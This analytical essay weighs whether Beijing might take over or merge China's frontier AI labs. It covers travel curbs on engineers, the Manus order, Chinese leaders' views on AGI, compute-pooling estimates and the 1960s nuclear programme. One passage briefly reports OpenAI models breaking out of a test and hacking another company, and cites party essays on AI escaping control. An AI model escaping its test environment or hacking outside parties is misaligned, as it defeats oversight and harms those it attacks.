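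In July, the State Council published rules on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. Officials may stop citizens from leaving if those citizens have broken the rules on technology exports and could endanger China's industrial or technological security. Someone who breaks the law abroad can lose the right to leave China for six months to three years after returning, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

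These published rules mainly penalise something a person has done, whereas the approval system covers engineers because of the jobs they hold, even if their records are spotless. In practice the distinction may be less clear. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that outsiders will learn how Beijing uses the rules only from actual cases. An engineer who is refused permission to attend a conference will probably not argue, knowing that a loosely worded offence could lead to an exit ban.

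The State Council rules belong on the first step because they are general regulation. The approval system reaches the fourth, if Bloomberg's reports are right, because it binds particular people and their employers cannot lawfully refuse on their behalf. No other move in 2026 goes as high. But the system controls only travel. No one has reported that officials decide which researchers may resign, whom a lab may hire or what its staff work on.

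Engineers can evidently still change jobs inside China. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that Hu Han, formerly a core engineer on Tencent's Hunyuan models, was raising money in October for his own start-up at a target valuation of several hundred million dollars. A government preparing to pool the country's best AI staff in one project would have some reason to stop them from leaving for new companies first.

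There is still a serious argument that the travel limits are preparation for a takeover. A takeover would give many researchers a reason to emigrate, since they would lose their share options and perhaps much of their freedom to choose research topics. A government planning one would therefore want to restrict travel before announcing it. The family rule fits this argument rather well. Vetting the holidays of an executive's children would do little to stop him from talking too freely at a conference abroad, but it makes sense if officials fear that whole families will leave for good. 吳 relays speculation that preventing this is the real aim.

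But Beijing had reasons to fear emigration even if it wasn't planning a takeover. American companies can pay Chinese researchers very large salaries, and a researcher who moves takes along years of knowledge about what works and what fails. Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits were meant to stop key technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States, as 黃 (2026) relays in *怕都跑去美國？*. If researchers can't leave, their knowledge stays in China regardless of who owns the lab, so the limits partly substitute for state ownership.

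Bloomberg also expects the travel limits to have a chilling effect, because young engineers may have to decide early in their careers whether to enter a sensitive field at home or go abroad while they still can. The limits keep listed people in China but give everyone else a reason to stay off the list. A takeover would make this worse, because merging the labs into a state body would presumably put many more people on the list at once.

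The travel limits are better evidence for the takeover view than the state money is, though they fit a fear of leaks at least as well. Reports that researchers need permission to resign, or to move between Chinese labs, would favor the takeover view, because such rules would do little to stop leaks to America but would be very useful for assigning staff to a national project.

### Manus and the rules on foreign deals

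In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus for about $2 billion (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for users. Its founders are Chinese, but the company had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law.

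Meta complied and began to separate the two companies' operations and data systems. By October Manus was independent again. According to Peng, it had raised more than $500 million in its first round since the split, was reopening its Beijing office and was hiring heavily.

The order is hard to place on the scale. Like a fourth-step order, it bound a named company, but it concerned who could own Manus and did not affect the firm's compute, staff or products. Because the NDRC runs China's security reviews of foreign investment, the order is best understood as general regulation applied to one deal. Its reach was unusual. Founders at other labs will have noticed that Beijing could still control Manus after the company moved its headquarters to another country.

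After Beijing forced Manus's American owner to give it up, Manus went back to being an independent start-up. If the leadership wanted AI companies in state ownership, this was an easy opportunity to steer one towards a state buyer. The case suggests that Beijing objected to an American owner but accepted a private one. It is a limited precedent, though, because Manus built its agents largely on other companies' models and is not a frontier lab, so the state had less to gain from owning it than from owning DeepSeek.

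In early June the authorities issued broader rules that tighten control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. These rules apply to every company in the same position and belong on the first step. In July, commerce ministry officials also raised the possibility of limiting who may fund domestic AI start-ups.

The June rules and the Manus order do little to show whether Beijing intends to take over the labs. It would have to stop anyone else from buying them before a takeover, but it would also block foreign buyers if it meant to leave the labs in private Chinese hands indefinitely. The United States screens foreign purchases of its technology companies, and few people take this as a sign that it intends to nationalise them.

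Frontier models need enormous amounts of capital, and a lab that can't freely take it from American investors has to find it in China, where the state owns much of the available capital. Moonshot made much the same switch while preparing its listing. State holdings in the labs would probably keep growing under the current rules even if nobody in Beijing wanted to take the labs over. So a larger state stake in DeepSeek's next round would be weak evidence of a coming takeover. It would be much stronger evidence if China Mobile exchanged its interest in Liang's partnership for voting shares of its own.

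## Whether Chinese leaders believe AGI is near

Beijing could have taken all these measures just to keep researchers and technology at home, without expecting AGI. Merging the labs because of AGI would be far more disruptive, and a government would be very unlikely to do it unless it expected AGI within a few years and thought it mattered a great deal who built it first.

Chinese leaders take AI very seriously and probably accept that AGI is possible, but there is little public evidence that they expect it soon. In 2026 the official press became more willing to discuss AI that surpasses people, but the state's plans and spending changed much less.

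### One Chinese term, two English ones

The best-known evidence that China's leaders believe in AGI is one sentence in the published summary of an April 2023 meeting on the economy, held five months after ChatGPT came out. In it, the Politburo, the party's leadership body of about two dozen officials, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, top leaders had never used the term before.

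Translators often render the term as "artificial general intelligence", and the labs use it in that sense. But *tongyong* also means "general-purpose", so the term can equally describe a chatbot that does many jobs moderately well, unlike a system that only recognises faces. A couple of months after the meeting, a People's Daily article referred to the Politburo's statement and explained the term as general-purpose AI, which it contrasted with specialised AI and described as being in its "early stages". Party newspapers often explain terse official summaries, so the article is good evidence of what the Politburo meant. Still, people were widely discussing AGI that spring, and the Politburo's members had very likely heard of the more ambitious meaning.

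The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, has one clause on AGI, and specialists still disagree about how to translate it. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, the analyst Paul Triolo writes that it promises to "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence. The writer Johanna Costigan translates the same clause as exploring "development pathways toward general-purpose AI". English readers will get quite different ideas of what Beijing wants depending on which version they read.

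### The case that AGI is central

In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) makes the fullest case that Chinese leaders believe AGI is near. He traces the term "general AI" from the 2017 national AI plan, which listed it as a research topic, to a series of local programmes. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI, known as BIGAI. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power and explore brain-inspired routes to general AI, and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divided the field into subfields such as embodied and scientific intelligence. The same month, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

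Much of this depends on how the Chinese term is translated. Johnson usually writes "AGI", but he calls Anhui's programme a plan for "General AI", and in a footnote he translates the title of Beijing's 2023 measures as "General Artificial Intelligence". Anhui's plan came with a contest that drew entries from more than 300 teams, and the province offered subsidies to winners who moved there. If "general-purpose AI" is the right translation, Anhui's plan is ordinary industrial promotion.

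BIGAI is better evidence because its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, whichever translation is used. It shows that officials were willing to fund AGI research before ChatGPT existed. But it doesn't show that they expected AGI soon, since governments also fund nuclear fusion research without expecting fusion power in the next few years.

Johnson's reading of Xi is the weakest part of his case, because by his method almost any ambitious statement about AI would count as a statement about AGI. He acknowledges that Xi didn't use the term "AGI" in his 2018 speech to the Politburo, but argues that the speech presupposed AGI ambitions. He then calls the April 2025 session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, partly because Xi spoke of "new-generation AI", a phrase that has covered general AI among many other things since 2017.

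His argument that adoption and frontier research support each other is more convincing. At the 2025 session, Xi asked for advances in basic theory as well as wider use of AI. A government can want both, so Beijing's focus on adoption doesn't prove that it has no interest in AGI.

### What the plans ask officials to do

Planning documents are better evidence than speeches, because ministries and provinces take their targets from the plans. If the leadership wanted AGI by 2030, it could secretly order a few labs to build it, but it would have trouble mobilising the whole bureaucracy without writing the goal down.

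The State Council issued its AI Plus plan in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan aims for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent society" by 2035. The adoption targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable the models are. Johnson argues that the plan "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but none of the passages he quotes from it contains the Chinese term for AGI.

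Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, up from six in the previous plan. Almost all of this material concerns applications, chips, data and infrastructure. The government's 2026 work report, which sets out tasks for a single year, does not mention general AI. Costigan infers that Beijing regards general AI as a longer-term goal, important enough for a five-year plan but not pressing enough for an annual one. The Five-Year Plan mentions very large computing clusters, which a serious attempt at AGI would need, but only as something to explore.

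Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is not AGI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes their focus on efficiency and adoption partly to a shortage of compute and capital. The shortage makes China's plans harder to interpret, because a government that couldn't buy enough chips to race for AGI might concentrate on adoption even if it privately expected AGI by 2030.

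### The believer and the sceptic

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between an imaginary believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and an imaginary sceptic. Much of the debate is about money and chips, where pretending is harder than in speeches.

| Evidence | The believer | The sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Local AGI plans | Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong are pooling compute and data, and looking beyond language models | The details are about health care, city management and self-driving cars |
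| Industry ministry funding | The ministry made AGI a priority | The projects involve data centres with 1,024 chips, and AGI shares the list with the metaverse |
| Liang Wenfeng's meetings with Xi and Premier Li Qiang | The state has recognised DeepSeek | Leaders meet many companies, and hardware firms got the best seats |
| Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years | The bank named computing centres as a priority | The money also covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, and state banks dislike risky research |
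| No giant computing clusters | American export controls keep the chips out | China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small clusters |
| Calls for restraint, such as Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's | Diplomacy, meant to avoid alarming Washington | Regulators really did make Baidu wait months to release its chatbot |

ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, finding no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. Perhaps the most telling detail is that China's chips are scattered. The state and its companies control many data centres, so Beijing could have concentrated chips in a few places without changing who owned any lab. The believer can fairly reply that a million chips of mixed origin and quality are not equivalent to a million of Nvidia's best, but export controls don't explain why China spread the chips it had so thinly.

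Part of the sceptic's case is now out of date. ChinaTalk pointed out that no major Chinese start-up, except possibly DeepSeek, was worth more than $3.3 billion. In October 2026, investors valued DeepSeek at more than $90 billion. However, this is stronger evidence of investors' views than of the Politburo's, because most of the money came from outside the state and the national AI fund's known spending was still small.

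Advisers' opinions are another clue, since few Politburo members can judge the technology for themselves. AI governance researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as promising but probably not enough. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, was less cautious. He wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from "weak AI" to "strong AI". "Strong AI" usually means human-level intelligence, so his article is clearer evidence of belief than the Politburo's sentence, though he was speaking only for himself.

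### What changed in 2026

The labs' leaders had spoken openly about pursuing AGI. Liang had called it DeepSeek's destination, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin had called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

By late 2026 Chinese labs were also talking openly about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies strike jacquesthibs as increasingly expecting AGI but not superintelligence, though Wu is evidently an exception.

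Founders' statements about AGI are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because founders need to impress investors and recruits. They matter mainly because officials hear them. A founder like Liang, who has met both Xi and the premier, could change their minds, but what he told them is not public.

Xi's most important statement of the year was his speech on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi 2026), he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and called for AI to remain "always under human control". This language is stronger than he would need if he were discussing only factory software. But he did not mention AGI in any of his four main points, and on the economy he returned to the familiar themes of open source, industrial upgrading and AI Plus. He gave no hint of when he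 expected machines to match people.

Other official publications printed very different views. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in a party theory magazine in June, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote that AI is a tool of production and not a separate mind. He warned that mystifying it could cause a strategic misjudgment, and hoped that China would avoid the West's "brute-force" reliance on ever more computing power. Two months later, a party journal in Jiangsu published *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* by Tang Shiqi (2026), a Peking University dean who thinks AI already reasons more rigorously than the strongest human brain but lacks human creativity. The party had evidently not settled on one view that everyone had to repeat.

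After OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked another company in July, an article on the website of the party journal *Qiushi* treated loss of control over AI as a real risk (Zhong Yan, 2026, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*). It cited Elon Musk's forecast that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030, but also the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced. Mythos, Anthropic's restricted hacking model, gave Beijing another reason to worry about security, but no senior Chinese leader appears to have publicly treated it as a sign that AGI is near.

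On 16 November, Qing Yuan (2026) warned in the *Qiushi* article *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

This translation is also disputable, because some Chinese readers take the phrase (智能爆发) to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The rest of the sentence makes the stronger reading more likely, since a burst of new products would not give AI goals of its own. The essay is good evidence that the party's main theory journal now takes seriously AI that at least matches human ability. But it gives no date, and it proposes international cooperation as the remedy. It does not call for a national project or even a slowdown.

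The essay also did not set a new line for everyone else. On 1 December the People's Daily published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), an article on how to keep AI controllable. Zhang, who heads Guangxi's academy of social sciences, mentions the danger of systems going out of control but does not mention AGI. He wants audits, early warnings and emergency drills. He also wants companies to take responsibility for the safety of their own models, which assumes that those companies will continue to exist.

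The tone of official writing has therefore moved somewhat towards the believer's position since ChinaTalk's debate. ChinaTalk had said that a change of tone and a radical centralisation of resources would together be a sign that Beijing might be starting to race for AGI, but the centralisation has not happened.

### Why belief would not settle the matter

Even if Xi became convinced that AGI would arrive by 2029, he might leave the labs in private hands, believing that several competing companies would build it faster than one state project. American labs have been telling US leaders for years that AGI is near, and those labs are still private companies.

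Chinese doctrine also favors relying on companies. Two days after Xi's July speech, the *Qiushi* commentary *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) repeated the party formula that the market should play the "decisive role" in allocating resources. The Five-Year Plan devotes a chapter to making companies the main force in innovation. Ben Murphy explains in DigiChina's forum that an unusually large share of Chinese research breakthroughs come from state universities and institutes, which struggle to turn them into products. A leader who agrees with him and suddenly wants AGI quickly would probably start by giving DeepSeek more chips.

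Chinese leaders who believe AGI is near have a stronger motive to take over the labs, but also more reason to avoid the disruption of a merger. If AGI is three years away, merging the labs could use up much of that time in arguments over managers, staff and computer systems. With fifteen years, Beijing would have time to reorganise them but little reason to hurry.

Chinese leaders would have the strongest reason to absorb the labs if they believed that AGI will be too powerful for any private owner to hold, even if state ownership slows its development. They might then take over the labs without caring much whether this helped China reach AGI first. A September column in the Beijing Youth Daily came fairly close to this view. Yu Yongjie (2026), in *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, blamed Western dread of AI on private capital that no one can restrain, and wrote that in China any force that affects society's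 fundamental welfare will be corrected. But a newspaper columnist doesn't speak for the Politburo, and "corrected" could mean a fine or an order as easily as a seizure.

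## What pooling the labs would gain and cost

Leaders who wanted AGI sooner might also consider a merger, because China is short of advanced chips and its labs split them among competing training runs. By using the chips for a single run, China could train a larger model than any of its labs can alone. But one management would then decide what everybody tried. The gain in compute would also come only once, and it would probably be smaller than the chip total suggests because China's hardware is mixed.

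### How much compute there is to pool

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The Chinese share includes chips made in China.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips available to Chinese firms by source and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world total. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.

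| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese firms bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | 1,026,000 |

The true total could be from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, mainly because smuggled chips and foreign rentals are hard to count. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's count falls to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total, which is close to the share Epoch AI estimates.

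Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have nearly 1.2 million, so all the chips on Chinese soil in ChinaTalk's count would equal the capacity of about one and a half such sites.

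New chips are also in short supply, and merging the labs wouldn't fix that. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

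Outsiders don't know how many chips each firm has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* groups all mainland Chinese customers together. But in a leaked talk with investors, Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*). That comes to perhaps 10,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of what Huawei has at Horinger, though DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips. ByteDance uses a very large cluster that Oracle runs in Malaysia.

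A merger of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax would pool talent much more than chips. To pool the chips, Beijing would have to bring in Huawei and the internet companies, whose hardware also runs shopping, video and cloud services.

### The gain from one large run

Suppose, for illustration, that five labs have equal compute and Beijing gives all of it to one training run, which then has five times as much as any single lab had. Assume also that the reducible error, the part of a model's prediction error that more training can remove, scales as compute to the power −0.05. The reducible error would then fall to 5^−0.05, or about 0.92, of its earlier level, a drop of about 8%. Nobody can say in advance whether that drop would make a model slightly better at useful work or much better.

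Measuring the gain in time avoids the exponent. Pooling would immediately give China a fivefold increase in frontier compute. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, that increase would otherwise take log 5 / log 4 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months.

Fourfold annual growth is at the high end of current figures. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Spending is an imperfect guide to growth in computing power because chip prices change. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that slower rate, pooling would be equivalent to about 21 months of growth.

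The labs are far from equal, however, and some of their chips won't work together. Both problems reduce the gain:

| Illustrative case | Compute for the largest run | Drop in reducible error | Months of growth at 4x a year | Months at 2.5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal labs, all chips usable | 5x | 8% | 14 | 21 |
| Five equal labs, chips of only three work together | 3x | 5% | 10 | 14 |
| One lab already has half the compute | 2x | 3% | 6 | 9 |

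After the merger, the lab's compute could grow only as fast as China's chip supply. If American compute quadrupled every year while China's doubled, the merged lab would fall behind by another factor of two each year and lose the fivefold gain in about two years and four months.

A lab can also make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest Ascend chips could finish a training run on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, and that 27,000 could do it in 90. So labs don't need to merge for a run of that size.

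But avoiding duplicate experiments may be a better reason to merge than a bigger training run. The final run may use a fifth or less of a research programme's compute. The rest goes to testing designs and data, training small experimental models and improving the main model afterwards. Five separate labs must repeat many of the same experiments, which a merged lab could run once.

Cunningham thinks a programme on K3's scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 of the new Ascend chips for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei in 2026 to make about 320,000 of the version best suited to training. That would be enough for three to six such programmes, with nothing left for customers. If the labs had to rely on these chips, some would have to stop competing even without a merger.

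### Why the chips do not add up

Chips from different makers are hard to combine into one training cluster. Thousands of chips have to exchange updates continually during training, and one slow machine can delay all the others. Each maker also has its own software, networking and number formats. Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips, though *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by the German think tank MERICS, mentions an Alibaba technique for combining foreign and domestic chips.

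Huawei's chips are also weakest at training frontier models, which is what a pooled lab would most want them for. An Nvidia GB300 does roughly three to five times as much work as an Ascend chip when serving users, but eight to ten times as much when training a frontier model. A merged lab would probably keep its Nvidia chips for the most important training runs, as DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to do, and use Huawei's for experiments and serving customers. That would be sensible, but it wouldn't make possible a training run five times as large.

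Mixed hardware should become less of a problem. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count, and Shen (2026) reports in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that more labs are trying domestic chips for the earlier phases of training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham finds this technically plausible, though LongCat performs below the leading models.

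The chips are also in many places. The NDRC's national computing network has eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. The network lets a start-up in Shanghai train a model in Inner Mongolia, but sending a job to one distant site is much easier than splitting it among sites that are far apart. Beijing could build a single giant site, as in the scenario *AI 2027*. But Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, opened the first building in June 2025 and reached 81,000 H100-equivalents only in August 2026. Construction could take longer than the 14 months that pooling saves, unless Beijing started well before the merger.

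A merged lab would also need chips to serve its customers. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino works backwards from the tasks that Chinese AI performs. He estimates that serving users takes at least 431,000 H100-equivalents, while training takes about 128,000, including the best chips. The training estimate covers five large companies, ten mid-sized labs and five state or military-linked users. If the merged lab kept its customers, it could therefore concentrate only a small part of China's compute on a new model.

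Corvino also assumes that only about 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next run. The figure is a rough guess, and his total depends heavily on it. If it is roughly right, Beijing could double the compute in use by raising the share to 40%, without changing who owns the labs, though many of the idle chips may be poor ones.

Losing access to chips abroad could be the biggest drawback of a merger. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use these chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But Moonshot's plans suggest that they matter a good deal for new models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it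 loses all its overseas compute. Part of that increase could come from customers competing with researchers for the chips left in China.

State ownership would give Washington an easy argument for cutting off this access to rented chips. They make up 36% of ChinaTalk's total, so if five equal labs merged and lost them all, the merged lab would have about 3.2 times the compute each had before, instead of five times. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, so the merged lab would also lose some of the best chips.

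### Fewer independent attempts

More compute helps only if researchers know what to do with it. Suppose AGI depends on a key method nobody has found yet, and each of five labs independently has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. A merged lab would have more chips and more good researchers than any single lab, but these would have to raise its chance of success from 20% to 67% to match the five separate labs.

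This calculation assumes the labs' chances are independent, which they aren't. The labs read the same papers, study one another's open models and hire one another's staff. They also train their models on the outputs of the same American systems, a method called distillation. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Chinese developers' growing use of it. Suppose the labs all follow the same ideas half the time, and so succeed or fail together, and are otherwise independent. Then the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 67%, or about 44%. If they always followed the same ideas, the chance would be 20%, the same as for a single lab.

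Copying after a discovery, by contrast, helps China, which benefits fully from one lab's success only if the other labs can learn the method. Published models and engineers who change jobs help them learn it quickly. Beijing would do best with labs that disagree about what to try until one of them succeeds, and then copy it.

Chinese researchers disagree about how to reach AGI. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu want to scale up language models, while others think AI has to learn from the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. American Affairs concludes that the central government hasn't chosen between these approaches. Competition can produce models like LongCat, a huge model that a food-delivery company trained on Chinese chips. A planner dividing up the work of a national project would be unlikely to give that company the job.

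A merged lab could keep five teams with different ideas, and in theory it would still have a 67% chance. But all five would depend on the same director and budget, whereas no single person can close all the labs when they are separate. A director who has to answer for waste has good reason to close the team that looks least promising.

### The price of competition

Chinese commentators call this kind of rivalry *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning exhausting competition that leaves everyone worse off. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as state direction does. He points out that ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. More than thirty provincial governments add to the rivalry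 by backing their own favoured companies.

Lin's evidence shows that the labs are rivals, which matters for the argument about independent attempts. But their price war produces no discoveries and leaves less money for research. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A merger would end the price war and leave more money for chips, though the merged lab might not be able to find any to buy. However, low prices help Beijing spread AI through the economy, and if officials decided that prices had fallen too far, they could restrain the cuts by regulation.

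Competition for staff has similar costs and benefits. Lin describes companies such as ByteDance and Tencent hiring researchers away from rivals with offers in the millions. He considers this wasteful when it replaces training new people. But it also lets good researchers leave bad managers, and it spreads knowledge between labs. Semafor reported in June that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department, so it has to offer people a reason to join.

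After a merger, researchers would have no comparable employer to move to. The state could pay them less, and would probably be under pressure to do so, since Beijing has limited the pay of top executives at central state companies since 2015. Researchers would also lose their share options. Even those who couldn't travel abroad could move to a trading firm or do only what their managers asked. Good figures on pay and resignations at China's state-owned AI labs are hard to find, so it is uncertain how many researchers would leave or work less. The loss would matter most for the few whose ideas are hard to replace.

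### Customers abroad

A state-owned lab would probably lose foreign customers, who already have doubts about sending data to Chinese companies. This could be expensive, since 19 of the 23 highest-earning Chinese AI applications made most of their money abroad, according to a Unique Research ranking reported by ForkLog. The ranking dates from when OpenAI earned $17 billion a year and covers applications of all kinds, so the frontier labs' dependence on foreign revenue could be quite different.

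More recent evidence shows heavy foreign use but much less income. Chinese models' share on OpenRouter, which offers developers many companies' models, rose from about 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*, an article by the Finnish asset manager Evli. Many foreign users can run open-weight models on servers outside China, so they have less to fear from a change of owner, but they may pay the lab nothing.

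No one seems to have measured how much state ownership itself would reduce a lab's sales. For example, a lab that made half its revenue abroad and lost half of those sales would lose a quarter of its revenue. Beijing could replace that money from the budget if it wanted AGI badly enough. It would have more trouble replacing rented Nvidia chips and the foreign developers who find faults in the lab's models.

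### When pooling would win

Pooling the labs would make the most sense if Chinese researchers already knew how to build AGI and lacked only the compute. More independent attempts would then add little, and every smaller training run would take chips from the one large enough to succeed.

The necessary run would also have to be the right size. If the largest lab could already manage it, there would be no need to merge, and if it took fifty times that lab's compute, pooling five equal labs wouldn't be enough. If it took between one and five times that lab's compute, the lab could eventually do it alone as its supply grew. That would take at most about 14 months if its compute quadrupled each year, or about 28 if it doubled. So a merger would have to take effect quickly, at a time when a lead of a year or two mattered a great deal.

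Slow growth in China's chip supply therefore strengthens the case for pooling, and a large stock of identical Huawei chips in a few places would too. The case would be stronger still if the US shut Chinese labs out of foreign data centres, because they would no longer have that access to lose in a state takeover.

Even under those conditions, Beijing could take command of compute without absorbing the labs, by giving one private lab first claim on the chips and telling the others to wait. Absorption would speed up the work further mainly if several labs each held part of the method and refused to share it.

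## The nuclear programme as precedent and the whole-nation system today

Between 1955 and 1970, China pooled its scientists to build an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb, missiles and a satellite, in a programme now known as Two Bombs, One Satellite. Officials who wanted a national project for AGI could copy this model, and the party already has a doctrine, the new-type whole-nation system, that it says descends from it. But in the 1960s the state already owned everything it mobilised, while under the modern doctrine it has mostly left private firms with their owners.

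### How the bomb programme worked

The party leadership decided in January 1955 to build a nuclear industry, at first with Soviet help. Moscow supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron, and in 1957 it agreed to sell China the equipment for enriching uranium. The alliance then broke down, and on 8 July 1960 the five Soviet specialists at the new enrichment plant in Lanzhou suddenly left. The plant's managers counted 1,395 problems with the installation, according to *From Decentralization to Centralization* (Cao, Jin and Qian, 2018).

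A year later the party moved people and equipment to the nuclear ministry by decree. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961) assigned the ministry 86 senior scientists and engineers, 14 party secretaries and directors of factories and mines, and 78 lower-ranking officials, all to arrive before October. The coal ministry had to hand over an experienced team of shaft sinkers, and the trade union federation had to hand over a large sanatorium. Planners were to transfer several machinery and instrument factories to the ministry and tell others to fill its orders first. All its supplies were to travel as military freight, for secrecy and speed.

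In 1962 the ministry proposed to test a bomb by 1964. On 3 November Mao approved a new body, the Central Special Committee, to oversee the work. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, with seven vice-premiers and seven ministers as members. It could move staff, materials and money across ministries that had little reason to share them. *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system* (Jiang, 2025) counts 26 ministries, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, institutes and universities in the effort. Jiang is a former party official at a uranium plant and writes to celebrate the programme, but other historians give similar figures.

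The committee also put the bomb ahead of other projects, settling on "the atomic bomb first" at its second meeting, on 29 November 1962 (Chen, 2025, *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system*). The ministry had already stopped building its plutonium line to concentrate on enriched uranium, and the nuclear submarine had to wait until 1965.

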